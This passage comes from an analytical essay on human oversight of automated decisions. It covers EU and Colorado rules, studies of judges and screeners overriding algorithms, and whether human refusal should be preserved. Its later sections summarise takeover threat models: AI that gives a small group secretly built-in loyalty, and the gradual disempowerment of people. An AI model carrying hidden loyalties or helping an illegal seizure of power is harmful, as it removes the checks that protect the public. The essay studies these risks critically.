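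SCHUFA's position would be stronger if lenders often departed from its scores. But a low override rate does not show whether staff deferred to the scores or agreed with them. The same problem arises with the Spanish police officers who used VioGén. A court therefore has to examine how the staff made their decisions.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff really influenced the outcome. It considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated.

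The ruling helped the drivers, but it gave Uber's reviewers no protection. If a reviewer had refused to deactivate an account, nothing in Article 22 would have stopped Uber from giving the work to somebody else. The GDPR forbids companies to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job, but it does not extend this protection to people who review individual decisions.

### Complaints to online platforms

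Under the Digital Services Act, software may remove a post without human involvement. Article 20 applies only if the user complains. Qualified staff must then supervise the platform's decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely on automated means alone.

Verfassungsblog notes that a review at this stage may come too late to prevent harm. It also helps only the people who complain. If a platform wrongly removes 10,000 posts and users complain about 500 of them, even perfect reviewers will restore only 500.

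"Supervision" is also a weaker word than "decision". A platform could argue that an employee who checks a sample of the software's rulings is supervising all of them. This matters a lot for Meta's shrinking moderation teams. If staff only have to oversee the system, rather than read every complaint themselves, a platform could handle a growing number of complaints with fewer and fewer people.

### Colorado's presumption

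Colorado puts the burden of proof on the employer. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that companies use to "materially influence" important decisions about people, including job applicants. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the governor signed the law in May 2026, and it replaces a 2024 AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

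The law does not require a reviewer for every decision. It attaches duties to any tool with a material influence, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. An employer can therefore try to avoid the duties by arguing that a person decided independently of the tool.

The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026 that make this harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it had a material influence. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that:

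- the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- they had the authority to carry out their own review;
- they had expertise in the subject;
- the employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The condition on authority may be weaker than it looks. The attorney general had proposed two standards in August, one of which Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, considered easier for companies to satisfy. The proposals included a decision maker's authority "to reach or change the decision" after an independent review. Authority to carry out a review is weaker, because a recruiter could be allowed to read every application and still have no power to reject the candidate the tool prefers.

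California's new rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, are clearer on this point. They apply only if a business uses the output without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan writes that, to count as involved, a reviewer must understand what the output means, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result. Time is not a separate condition, although six seconds would hardly be enough for a reviewer to analyse the output.

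### The hiring example

Colorado's rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but according to the example, the manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review.

Suppose there are 12 finalists, and the manager spends 30 minutes on each one's work samples and 45 minutes on each interview. Calendar entries and interview notes would document these 15 hours of work. The manager then hires Ana, whom the tool ranked first. The employer can still argue that the score did not determine the outcome, because the example depends on the review and does not require the manager to disagree with the tool.

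If the manager instead hires Ana only because she is at the top of the list, the result is the same, but Staney concludes that the employer could no longer rebut the presumption. He also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which warns employers that saying a human made the final call is not enough.

The manager's 15 hours do not help applicants who never reached the final round. If the tool had cut 400 applicants to 12, nobody would have read the other 388 applications. Under the August draft of the rules, the presumption could also apply to tools that narrow the options, set a threshold or screen what the decision maker sees, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. An employer would find it very hard to prove that it had independently reviewed applications that no person had opened.

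### What the employer must do if the tool is covered

Staney reports that an employer that cannot rebut the presumption must send a rejected candidate an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days and answer a request for more information within 15. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review.

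This is the only Colorado requirement that rules out replacing the reviewer with an automated check. The employer can still replace one person with another, and could send every request to whichever employee most often upholds the original decision, which would be reviewer shopping by the organisation itself.

The law requires human review only where it is commercially reasonable. The law firm Ogletree asks whether reviewing every rejected applicant could be reasonable for an employer that rejects hundreds or thousands, compared with one whose résumé-sorting tool screens out only fifteen. Employers that reject many applicants, whose reviewers probably have the least time, may have the best excuse for not reviewing them.

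Many employers may prefer these duties to a thorough review at the start. Reading the 388 rejected applications for ten minutes each would take about 65 hours. If 2% of those applicants asked for a human review, and each review took an hour, the employer would spend about eight hours on reviews, plus the cost of sending the explanations. The law would then give applicants better information and lead to some appeals, but reviewers would veto hardly any decisions before they took effect.

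The explanations may not reveal much about the reviewer's power. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required employers to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one example, a landlord tells a tenant that an automated system produced a score for the security deposit and that an employee reviewed the score and the data behind it. That statement would be true whether or not the employee had ever changed a score.

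Colorado's law could protect some reviewers indirectly, because its definition of a consumer includes employees. Suppose a company uses software to rank its reviewers by speed and dismisses the slowest. If the ranking materially influenced the dismissals, those reviewers might be entitled to an explanation and a human review of the decision. If a manager dismissed a reviewer for frequent objections without using such software, the law would not require an explanation or a review.

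### Adopted, but not yet enforceable

The attorney general had adopted the rules, but they were still not final in early December 2026. A court order also prevents him from enforcing the law for now. xAI had sued over the 2024 law, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that all three parties then asked for a pause.

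The *Minute Order* (2026) issued by the US District Court for the District of Colorado on 27 April also covers any law that replaced the 2024 law in the same legislative session. It gives xAI 28 days after final adoption of the rules to request a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The deadline would be 17 December if counted from 19 November, but it may be later because the rules were not yet final.

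The attorney general may not start an investigation or enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also rules out later enforcement for any violation that occurs before that date. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, for example, the attorney general could never penalize an employer for ignoring the law from 1 January to 15 March.

Enforcement may be mild even after that. Staney notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, that companies get 60 days to correct a violation, and that rejected applicants get no new right to sue. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) was written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber objects that this promise does not bind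 future enforcement and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. It asked for at least twelve months to comply, a grace period or staged deadlines.

Expected penalties are part of an owner's cost of removing a reviewer, but Colorado's law currently adds almost nothing to them. Even if fully enforced, the law would penalise an employer for failing to prove independent review, but not for replacing an independent reviewer with an obedient one who documents the reviews.

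### The case against requiring a human

Some legal scholars think rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security, which leads agencies to adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

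*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, expecting to get the strengths of both. But people and machines affect one another, and the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. One example is the radiologists who read mammograms less accurately after a wrong suggestion from an AI system.

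Crootof and colleagues also argue that legislators need to decide what the human reviewer is for. They distinguish several roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. These roles call for different powers. A reviewer needs time, information and a veto to correct errors, but can take the blame without any of them.

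An employer can therefore benefit from a reviewer with no real authority. Suppose a recruiter has two minutes to review each of 200 applications, and her manager dislikes disagreement. If the tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer can say that a trained professional made the decision. The recruiter may not deserve the blame by the standard that Sterz and colleagues propose, but she is the obvious person to blame because she signed the decision.

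Crootof and colleagues use the European Union's 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". The final Act has attracted similar criticism. According to a Verfassungsblog post, Article 14 assumes that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities", since they have to monitor a system, interpret it, detect its faults and decide when to stop it.

Verfassungsblog also makes the opposite criticism, that lawmakers may trust people too readily because human errors are familiar, and so keep poor human practices when a well-designed system would do better. Meta's test results illustrate this risk. Giving reviewers more authority does not make them useful if they make more mistakes than the software.

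The critics still want these systems regulated. Green would require an agency to show that the planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to get public approval. Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole arrangement, including how the organisation treats its staff, and cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models. An employer's habit of replacing strict reviewers would be relevant under either approach, but it mostly isn't under a rule that only requires a qualified person.

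### Records as evidence

A duty to document human review at least creates evidence that would otherwise not exist. Staney cannot remember anyone in his 20 years in the industry asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision. "We tracked how fast," he writes. "We never tracked how." An employer that wants to rebut Colorado's presumption will have to start keeping records of how its reviewers reach decisions.

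Uber lost its case because it could not show that its reviewers had made a real difference, so the weak record hurt the company rather than the drivers. In *Lokken*, by contrast, the plaintiffs needed a court order, more than two years after they sued, to get UnitedHealth's records on how it evaluates and disciplines reviewers.

The quality of the evidence depends on what employers have to record. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules, asks for records of what human reviewers actually considered. A rejected applicant could then point to a certificate that the reviewer had overlooked. A record showing only that someone clicked "reviewed" at 10:42 would help the applicant little, but an investigator could use such records to see that the same person had clicked it 90 times that hour.

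This helps answer the criticism that human review is only for show, because records make sham reviews easier to expose. It answers less well the criticism that review shifts blame onto the reviewer. To rebut the presumption, an employer has to document that the reviewer had enough time, authority and expertise. If the decision is wrong, the same file becomes evidence that the reviewer was at fault. That is fair if the file is accurate, but not if the reviewer lacked the authority it describes.

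Employers can also use records against strict reviewers. An employer that has never counted how often each recruiter disagreed with the tool will now have the data to do so. If it dislikes disagreement, it can use the counts to decide whose contract to renew.

### Token overrides

Colorado counts a departure from the tool's output as evidence that the tool did not determine the decision, so an employer might be tempted to stage some departures. Suppose a company fills 50 jobs a year, each from a tool's ranking of 40 applicants. Its managers hire the top-ranked candidate 45 times without reading the applications. In the other five cases, their superiors tell them to hire the second-ranked candidate, and they do. If the top two usually have almost the same score, these overrides make little difference to the company, and it can report that its managers depart from the tool 10% of the time.

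An override would have counted for more under the August draft. Fisher Phillips explains that the presumption then applied only if the output was consistent with the final outcome, so overriding the output would have automatically removed that decision from the presumption. Under the adopted rules, the presumption applies because the manager saw the output, and an override is only one kind of evidence against it.

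Five overrides would help the company more if regulators accepted them as evidence about the other 45 decisions. If an override counts only for the decision it changed, an applicant for one of the other 45 jobs could still rely on the presumption. Even if the whole pattern counts, the company would have trouble with the evidence of review time. Reading 2,000 applications for six minutes each takes 200 hours. If the managers' calendars show only 20 hours, they spent an average of 36 seconds on each application.

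An investigator could also look at which overrides the managers made. These invented figures compare the company with one whose managers read everything.

| | Token overrides | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs filled | 50 | 50 |
| Candidate hired was not ranked first | 5 | 5 |
| Of those five, ranked second | 5 | 1 |
| Of those five, ranked sixth or lower | 0 | 3 |
| Average time per application | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |

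The override rate is 10% in both companies, but only the managers in the second column found good candidates whom the tool had underrated. That difference alone would not be conclusive, because a very accurate tool might leave honest managers with nothing to correct except the order of the top two.

Token overrides are therefore unlikely to satisfy a regulator who examines all the evidence, but they might satisfy one who only has time to check the override rate. They could also harm applicants, because a manager who needs one more override before the end of the year may reject the best candidate to get it. Like naviHealth's length-of-stay target, an override quota replaces the reviewer's judgment with a number, although it pushes reviewers in the opposite direction.

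The hiring manager in Colorado's example can probably rebut the presumption without overriding the tool, so honest employers have less reason to stage overrides. But this also means that an employer could pass the test with a reviewer who is afraid to disagree. For example, a recruiter with ten years' experience might read every application, spend an hour on the finalists and have written authority to choose. She might conclude that the tool recommended the wrong person but hire him anyway, because the manager who bought the tool will decide next month whether to renew her contract.

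The reviewer's employer could truthfully document her independent review, time, authority and expertise. These all concern her ability to notice a mistake, and she did notice it. An investigator would need a note of her opinion from before she saw the ranking, or a record of what had happened to colleagues who disagreed, to discover that she was afraid to act. Colorado's list includes neither. The European trading rules come closer to addressing this problem because they bar firms from making risk staff subordinate to the traders they monitor.

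## What is lost when a human veto disappears?

Laws that require a human reviewer are based on the assumption that the reviewer improves decisions. Some companies that build and use AI agents now dispute this, and several large studies support them. If people who overrule software usually make decisions worse, an organisation that replaces them loses little accuracy and may gain some. It could still lose a different protection, because a person can refuse an order that software would carry out.

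### Amazon's case against human approval

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that human approval is not the gold standard many companies take it for. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compared people who review AI agents to nurses in an emergency room. A new nurse runs to every alarm. After weeks of false alarms she ignores some, nothing terrible happens, and ignoring them becomes normal until one alarm is real. Brandwine said that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

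Amazon instead holds an employee responsible for an agent's actions without requiring them to approve each step. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. If the agent causes an outage, that employee is accountable. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the testers caught only six that the classifier missed, which supports Brandwine's view of human attention. Meta's figures on moderation errors also support it, if they are accurate. But Amazon is not neutral. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon sells the cloud services on which customers run agents, and that waiting for human approval slows those agents down.

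After a series of outages, Amazon required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon maintained only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. The rule is compatible with Brandwine's argument if senior engineers see few enough changes to read them properly.

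Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating people to oversee AI can become more difficult and costly as the AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows part of the reason. Suppose that checking an output carefully takes $2 worth of effort, and the employer pays a bonus for each error found. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least $20 if one output in ten is wrong, and $2,000 if one in a thousand is. An employer who loses $500 from an average error would pay for the checks in the first case but not in the second.

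### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

The best measurement of how good human overrides are comes from a study of judges using software much simpler than today's AI. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. From 2016 to early 2020, the judges used an algorithm that added up points for factors such as a defendant's age at first arrest and past convictions. It scored the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges were legally required to consider only these risks, so the study had a clear standard for a good decision.

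A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 70 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 70 with the lowest risk scores. The effect of her overrides is:

her misconduct rate − the algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

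A positive result means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. The second term is hard to measure because nobody knows how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

One study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For every 10,000 defendants released, that would be 240 more who missed court or were arrested again.

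The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in political affiliation and years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's data in much the same way, so the difference probably came from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

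A court that automated every decision would do better than the average judge, but it would lose the few judges who outperform the algorithm. It could not identify those judges by counting overrides, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did.

### Advice that people follow too readily

Language models can give reasons for their recommendations, which might help a reviewer spot a bad one. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage* with GPT-4, now an old model. They asked 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to screen 48 entries to a 2024 MIT Solve competition for ideas to improve global health. The screeners sometimes worked alone, sometimes saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and sometimes also saw its written reasons.

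Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts were swayed as easily as the other screeners.

The two versions of the research differ on whether this improved their decisions. In the conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), people screened better with either kind of AI help than alone, and the written reasons added nothing to quality. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. With reasons attached, screeners rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts would have passed. In both versions, the reasons made people more compliant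 without improving on the bare recommendation, and neither version measures what became of the projects.

Doctors may react in a similar way. Digital Health Insights reports on a Nature Medicine study in which primary care physicians and members of the public examined pictures of skin lesions. Adding an explanation to the AI's diagnosis sometimes did more harm than good.

These results partly support changing what reviewers see. Screeners who clicked around more before deciding were more likely to override GPT-4 when it rejected an entry on factual grounds. This could mean that closer reading exposes errors, or that screeners who already disagree with GPT-4 look for evidence to support their view.

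### Professionals who follow too little

People can also ignore advice they should take. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending in more detail than the European Data Protection Supervisor does. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game that tested whether they repaid money they had been lent. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted how well an applicant would do. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals chose between pairs of these applicants, and earned more if the person they chose did well.

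One version of the software used applicants' gender and nationality, and the other left them out. The researchers told the professionals which version they had. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either version every time. Yet even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. As a result, they earned no more than colleagues who had no software.

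The overseers' independence did not make them fairer. Without the software they slightly favoured women, and with the discriminatory version they favoured men. They overrode the fair version partly to choose the kinds of applicants they preferred. In this experiment, the overseers let through much of the discriminatory version's bias and lost some of the fair version's benefit.

### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

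A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see whether working professionals notice when a machine is wrong. Screeners at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. From August 2016, the county's software gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Some scores were wrong because the system retrieved incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the scores the screeners should have seen, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

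Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to worry. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports.

Screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to turn down reports that the system flagged as the most dangerous. They were less likely to investigate reports that the system had flagged by mistake, but they still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all flagged reports.

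De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what happens when software breaks, whereas the bail algorithm was working normally. Reviewers could therefore lower accuracy slightly in an ordinary month but prevent a disaster when a data feed fails, and a test that covers only ordinary months would lead an organisation to remove them.

### Private information, feedback and freedom to disagree

Allegheny's screeners had information that the software lacked, because they heard the call and could look up the family's correct records. The professionals in the European experiment had the same facts about applicants as the software, so they could add little except their own preferences. Extra information is not enough by itself, since most of the bail judges used it badly. Allegheny's screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people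 hired later would do as well.

Reviewers also need to find out whether their overrides were right. The European professionals complained that they got no such feedback, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. A bail judge may hear that someone she released committed a crime, but she can never learn that someone she detained would have behaved well, which could teach her to be too strict. None of these experiments gave some reviewers feedback and withheld it from others, however, so the effect of feedback is less certain than that of private information.

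Even a reviewer who knows better than the software needs the freedom to disagree with it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that American judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the vote, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. The judges' skill can hardly have risen and fallen in a few weeks, so the prospect of losing their jobs probably changed their decisions. It may have made them harsher rather than more obedient to the algorithm, since voters are more likely to punish a judge for a crime by someone she released than for detaining someone unnecessarily.

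A recommendation can make one choice safer for a judge even if it provides no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, compared bail decisions made with and without recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. If a released defendant reoffends, a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it, while one who went against it takes all the blame.

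### Refusing an order that the software would follow

All of these studies compare people with software on a task whose goal is already settled, such as predicting who will miss court. A veto can also matter when the goal itself is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a hiring system whose supplier defines fairness by a statistical measure. The overseer's job under the AI Act includes protecting applicants' fundamental rights, so she has to consider European discrimination law even if the system meets the supplier's measure.

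Australia's Robodebt scheme had a flaw that more accurate arithmetic would not have fixed. It calculated many debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight, a method that turned out to have no basis in law. Somebody had to refuse to send the notices, but most of the employees who processed them did not refuse.

A refusal can warn the public even when it fails to stop an order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. But the public now knew that the country's two most senior law officers would rather lose their jobs than obey, which it would not have learned if software had dismissed Cox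 on command. After an outcry, Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

### Two arguments about power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this concern to whole societies. Its first premise is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The second is that AI could come to do most of this work better or more cheaply. The third is that competition will push even reluctant organisations to adopt AI, because their rivals will otherwise gain an advantage.

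Companies and states would therefore have less reason to consider what people want. Votes and laws would remain, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these would be enough without the dependence on people that has supported them. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the laws. People could lose control without anyone planning it, through many separate decisions that each looked sensible, and be unable to get it back.

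The premise about competition seems the most secure, given how quickly Meta and Anthropic have automated reviews. The step from economic dependence to political power is more doubtful. Retired people and children have little economic power, yet many states spend heavily on them. Defenders can reply that these groups have relatives who work and vote, and that no modern state has had to do without almost everybody's labour.

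*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers people who do plan to take power. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs help from many others, such as soldiers, police and officials.
2. These people can refuse, and the fear that they will refuse deters some attempts.
3. Advanced AI could do much of their work.
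4. A small group could get AI that obeys it, by openly making the AI loyal to a leader, by secretly building in such a loyalty, or by having sole access to the most powerful systems.
5. The group would then need far fewer people to agree, and an important check on it would be gone.

Mass surveillance used to require the cooperation of many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and even more informers in a country of about 16 million. A government whose software could read every message would need to persuade far fewer people to cooperate.

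The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because AI that would not help with an illegal seizure of power would leave the check in place. Accuracy does not protect against this, since a system that is better at doing what its owner wants is also more useful to an owner who wants something unlawful. Brandwine also mentioned that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail and agents do not. Although fear for their jobs makes reviewers compliant, fear of jail can make them refuse. Amazon holds the person who deployed the agent responsible, which works well against carelessness but less well if that person gave the unlawful order and expects to control the courts.

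### Is human refusal worth keeping?

There are many historical reasons to doubt that people will refuse harmful orders. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 men followed instructions to give another person what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest level, and many real officials have done worse with less prompting.

But a check can work even if each person rarely refuses, as long as the order needs many people. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If an order needs ten people, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If it needs 200, the chance is about 98%, though real people influence one another, so the actual figure would be lower. One refusal may not stop the order, but it can delay it or bring it to the attention of a journalist or a court. If copies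 of one AI model do all 200 jobs and respond to the order in the same way, there is in effect only one decision. If the model is as likely to refuse as a person, the chance of a refusal falls to 2%. Leaders also avoid giving orders they expect people to refuse, which makes the check look weaker than it is.

A more serious objection is that people also refuse orders they ought to follow. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court had just made legal throughout the country. A federal judge jailed her for five days, and her deputies issued the licences. The public benefited because others could do her job. The European professionals who overrode a fair system to suit their own preferences used the same kind of discretion that a conscientious recruiter would use to override a discriminatory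 one. A society that protects refusal has to accept some bad refusals or give somebody, such as a court, the power to decide which refusals are justified.

AI could also be built to refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law and decline to help with coups, and that outside experts check them for secret loyalties. Unlike a human reviewer, such a system would not tire after 50 requests, and an employer could not frighten it with dismissal.

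The owner of an AI model that refuses orders could still change it. A leader facing 200 reluctant officials has to replace or persuade each of them, and some will tell others about the order, whereas a leader facing one model that refuses needs only a few engineers to retrain it or a more compliant model to replace it. In the terms used for human reviewers, selection would work extremely well on such a model, although deterrence would not. Its refusals are therefore only as secure as the arrangements that stop its owner from altering or replacing it.

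### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, a supplier to the US Department of Defense, sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows officials to keep a supplier out of government contracts.

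The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This argument reflects reasonable concerns. A military that relies on a model during an operation needs to know that the model's maker will not change how it behaves or withdraw it. Voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company, so it is fair to ask why those managers should decide what the armed forces may do within the law.

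One argument for Anthropic's position is that a supplier is normally free to decide what it sells and on what terms, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The limits Anthropic asked for concerned the two uses in which human refusal has mattered most. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers who might refuse to fire, and automated surveillance could remove the need for most of the analysts who might object. Existing law may also be a weak limit if legislators wrote it when mass surveillance was too expensive.

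Courts have so far reached different conclusions under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling against the company still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

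Anthropic is like a reviewer whose employer has other candidates. OpenAI and Google also make leading models, so the Pentagon can go without Claude, though with some delay and retraining. The designation also makes refusal riskier for those other suppliers, just as firing one reviewer can make it riskier for the whole team. A supplier can build refusals into a model only because it can influence how the model behaves. If the majority's reasoning stands, the government can treat that same influence as grounds for excluding the supplier.

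## How can a veto be protected and tested?

An owner who dislikes a veto will remove the reviewer if that is easier than obeying. Lawmakers, regulators and unions can protect the veto by making removal harder or by taking the choice of reviewer away from the owner. They can also require approval from whoever holds the reviewer's job before anything goes ahead, so that removing a reviewer doesn't let the owner proceed without approval.

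| Protection | Effect on the owner | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on dismissal | Adds legal costs, or makes the dismissal invalid | Abolish the post in a reorganisation |
| Fixed term | Forces the owner to wait | Offer renewal to a compliant reviewer |
| Outside appointment or random assignment | Takes away the choice of successor | Lobby whoever makes the appointment |
| Public notice of removal | Adds delay and bad publicity | Wait out the notice period, or ignore it |
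| Professional licence | Shrinks the pool of substitutes | Find a more lenient licence holder |
| Union agreement | Turns a dispute with one reviewer into a dispute with many | Move the work elsewhere |
| Whistleblower protection | Adds a penalty for retaliation | Give another reason for the dismissal |
| Required approval | Keeps the project blocked after the reviewer leaves | Appoint a compliant successor |

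A licence also gives reviewers a reason not to approve too much, if the licensing body punishes careless approvals. A union agreement can require the employer to justify a dismissal to an outside arbitrator, but it can't protect workers whose jobs disappear before they have a union. TikTok's London moderators say this happened to them. Each protection has a gap, so they work better together. The Gujarat experiment, for example, combined random assignment with fixed fees and surprise checks.

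### Data protection officers

The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law and monitors whether they follow it. The officer has no veto, but the organisation may not give her instructions about these tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for doing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management.

Leistritz, a German company, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave her notice because it planned to outsource its legal advice and data protection work. The GDPR alone might not have helped her, since it prohibits only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks. But under German law, a company that is legally required to have an officer can dismiss her only for "just cause", which means facts serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. This protection continues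 for a year after she leaves the role. The lower German courts held that outsourcing was not a just cause and that the dismissal was invalid.

In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that countries may protect officers in this way, even against dismissals unrelated to their work. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Leistritz wanted to punish its officer for her advice, and German law did not require her to prove that it did. An employer can easily present the removal of a strict reviewer as a reorganisation, and a reviewer protected only against retaliation would then have to prove her employer's motive.

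But the court also held that national law may not keep an officer in her job if she no longer has the necessary professional qualities or does not carry out her tasks as the GDPR requires.

In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union added another limit when it held that national law may not protect a data protection officer from removal if a conflict of interests prevents the officer from acting independently. X-FAB's officer also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The company removed him as officer in December 2017 at the request of the state's data protection authority, and later argued that the two roles conflicted. The court left the German courts to decide whether he had such a conflict.

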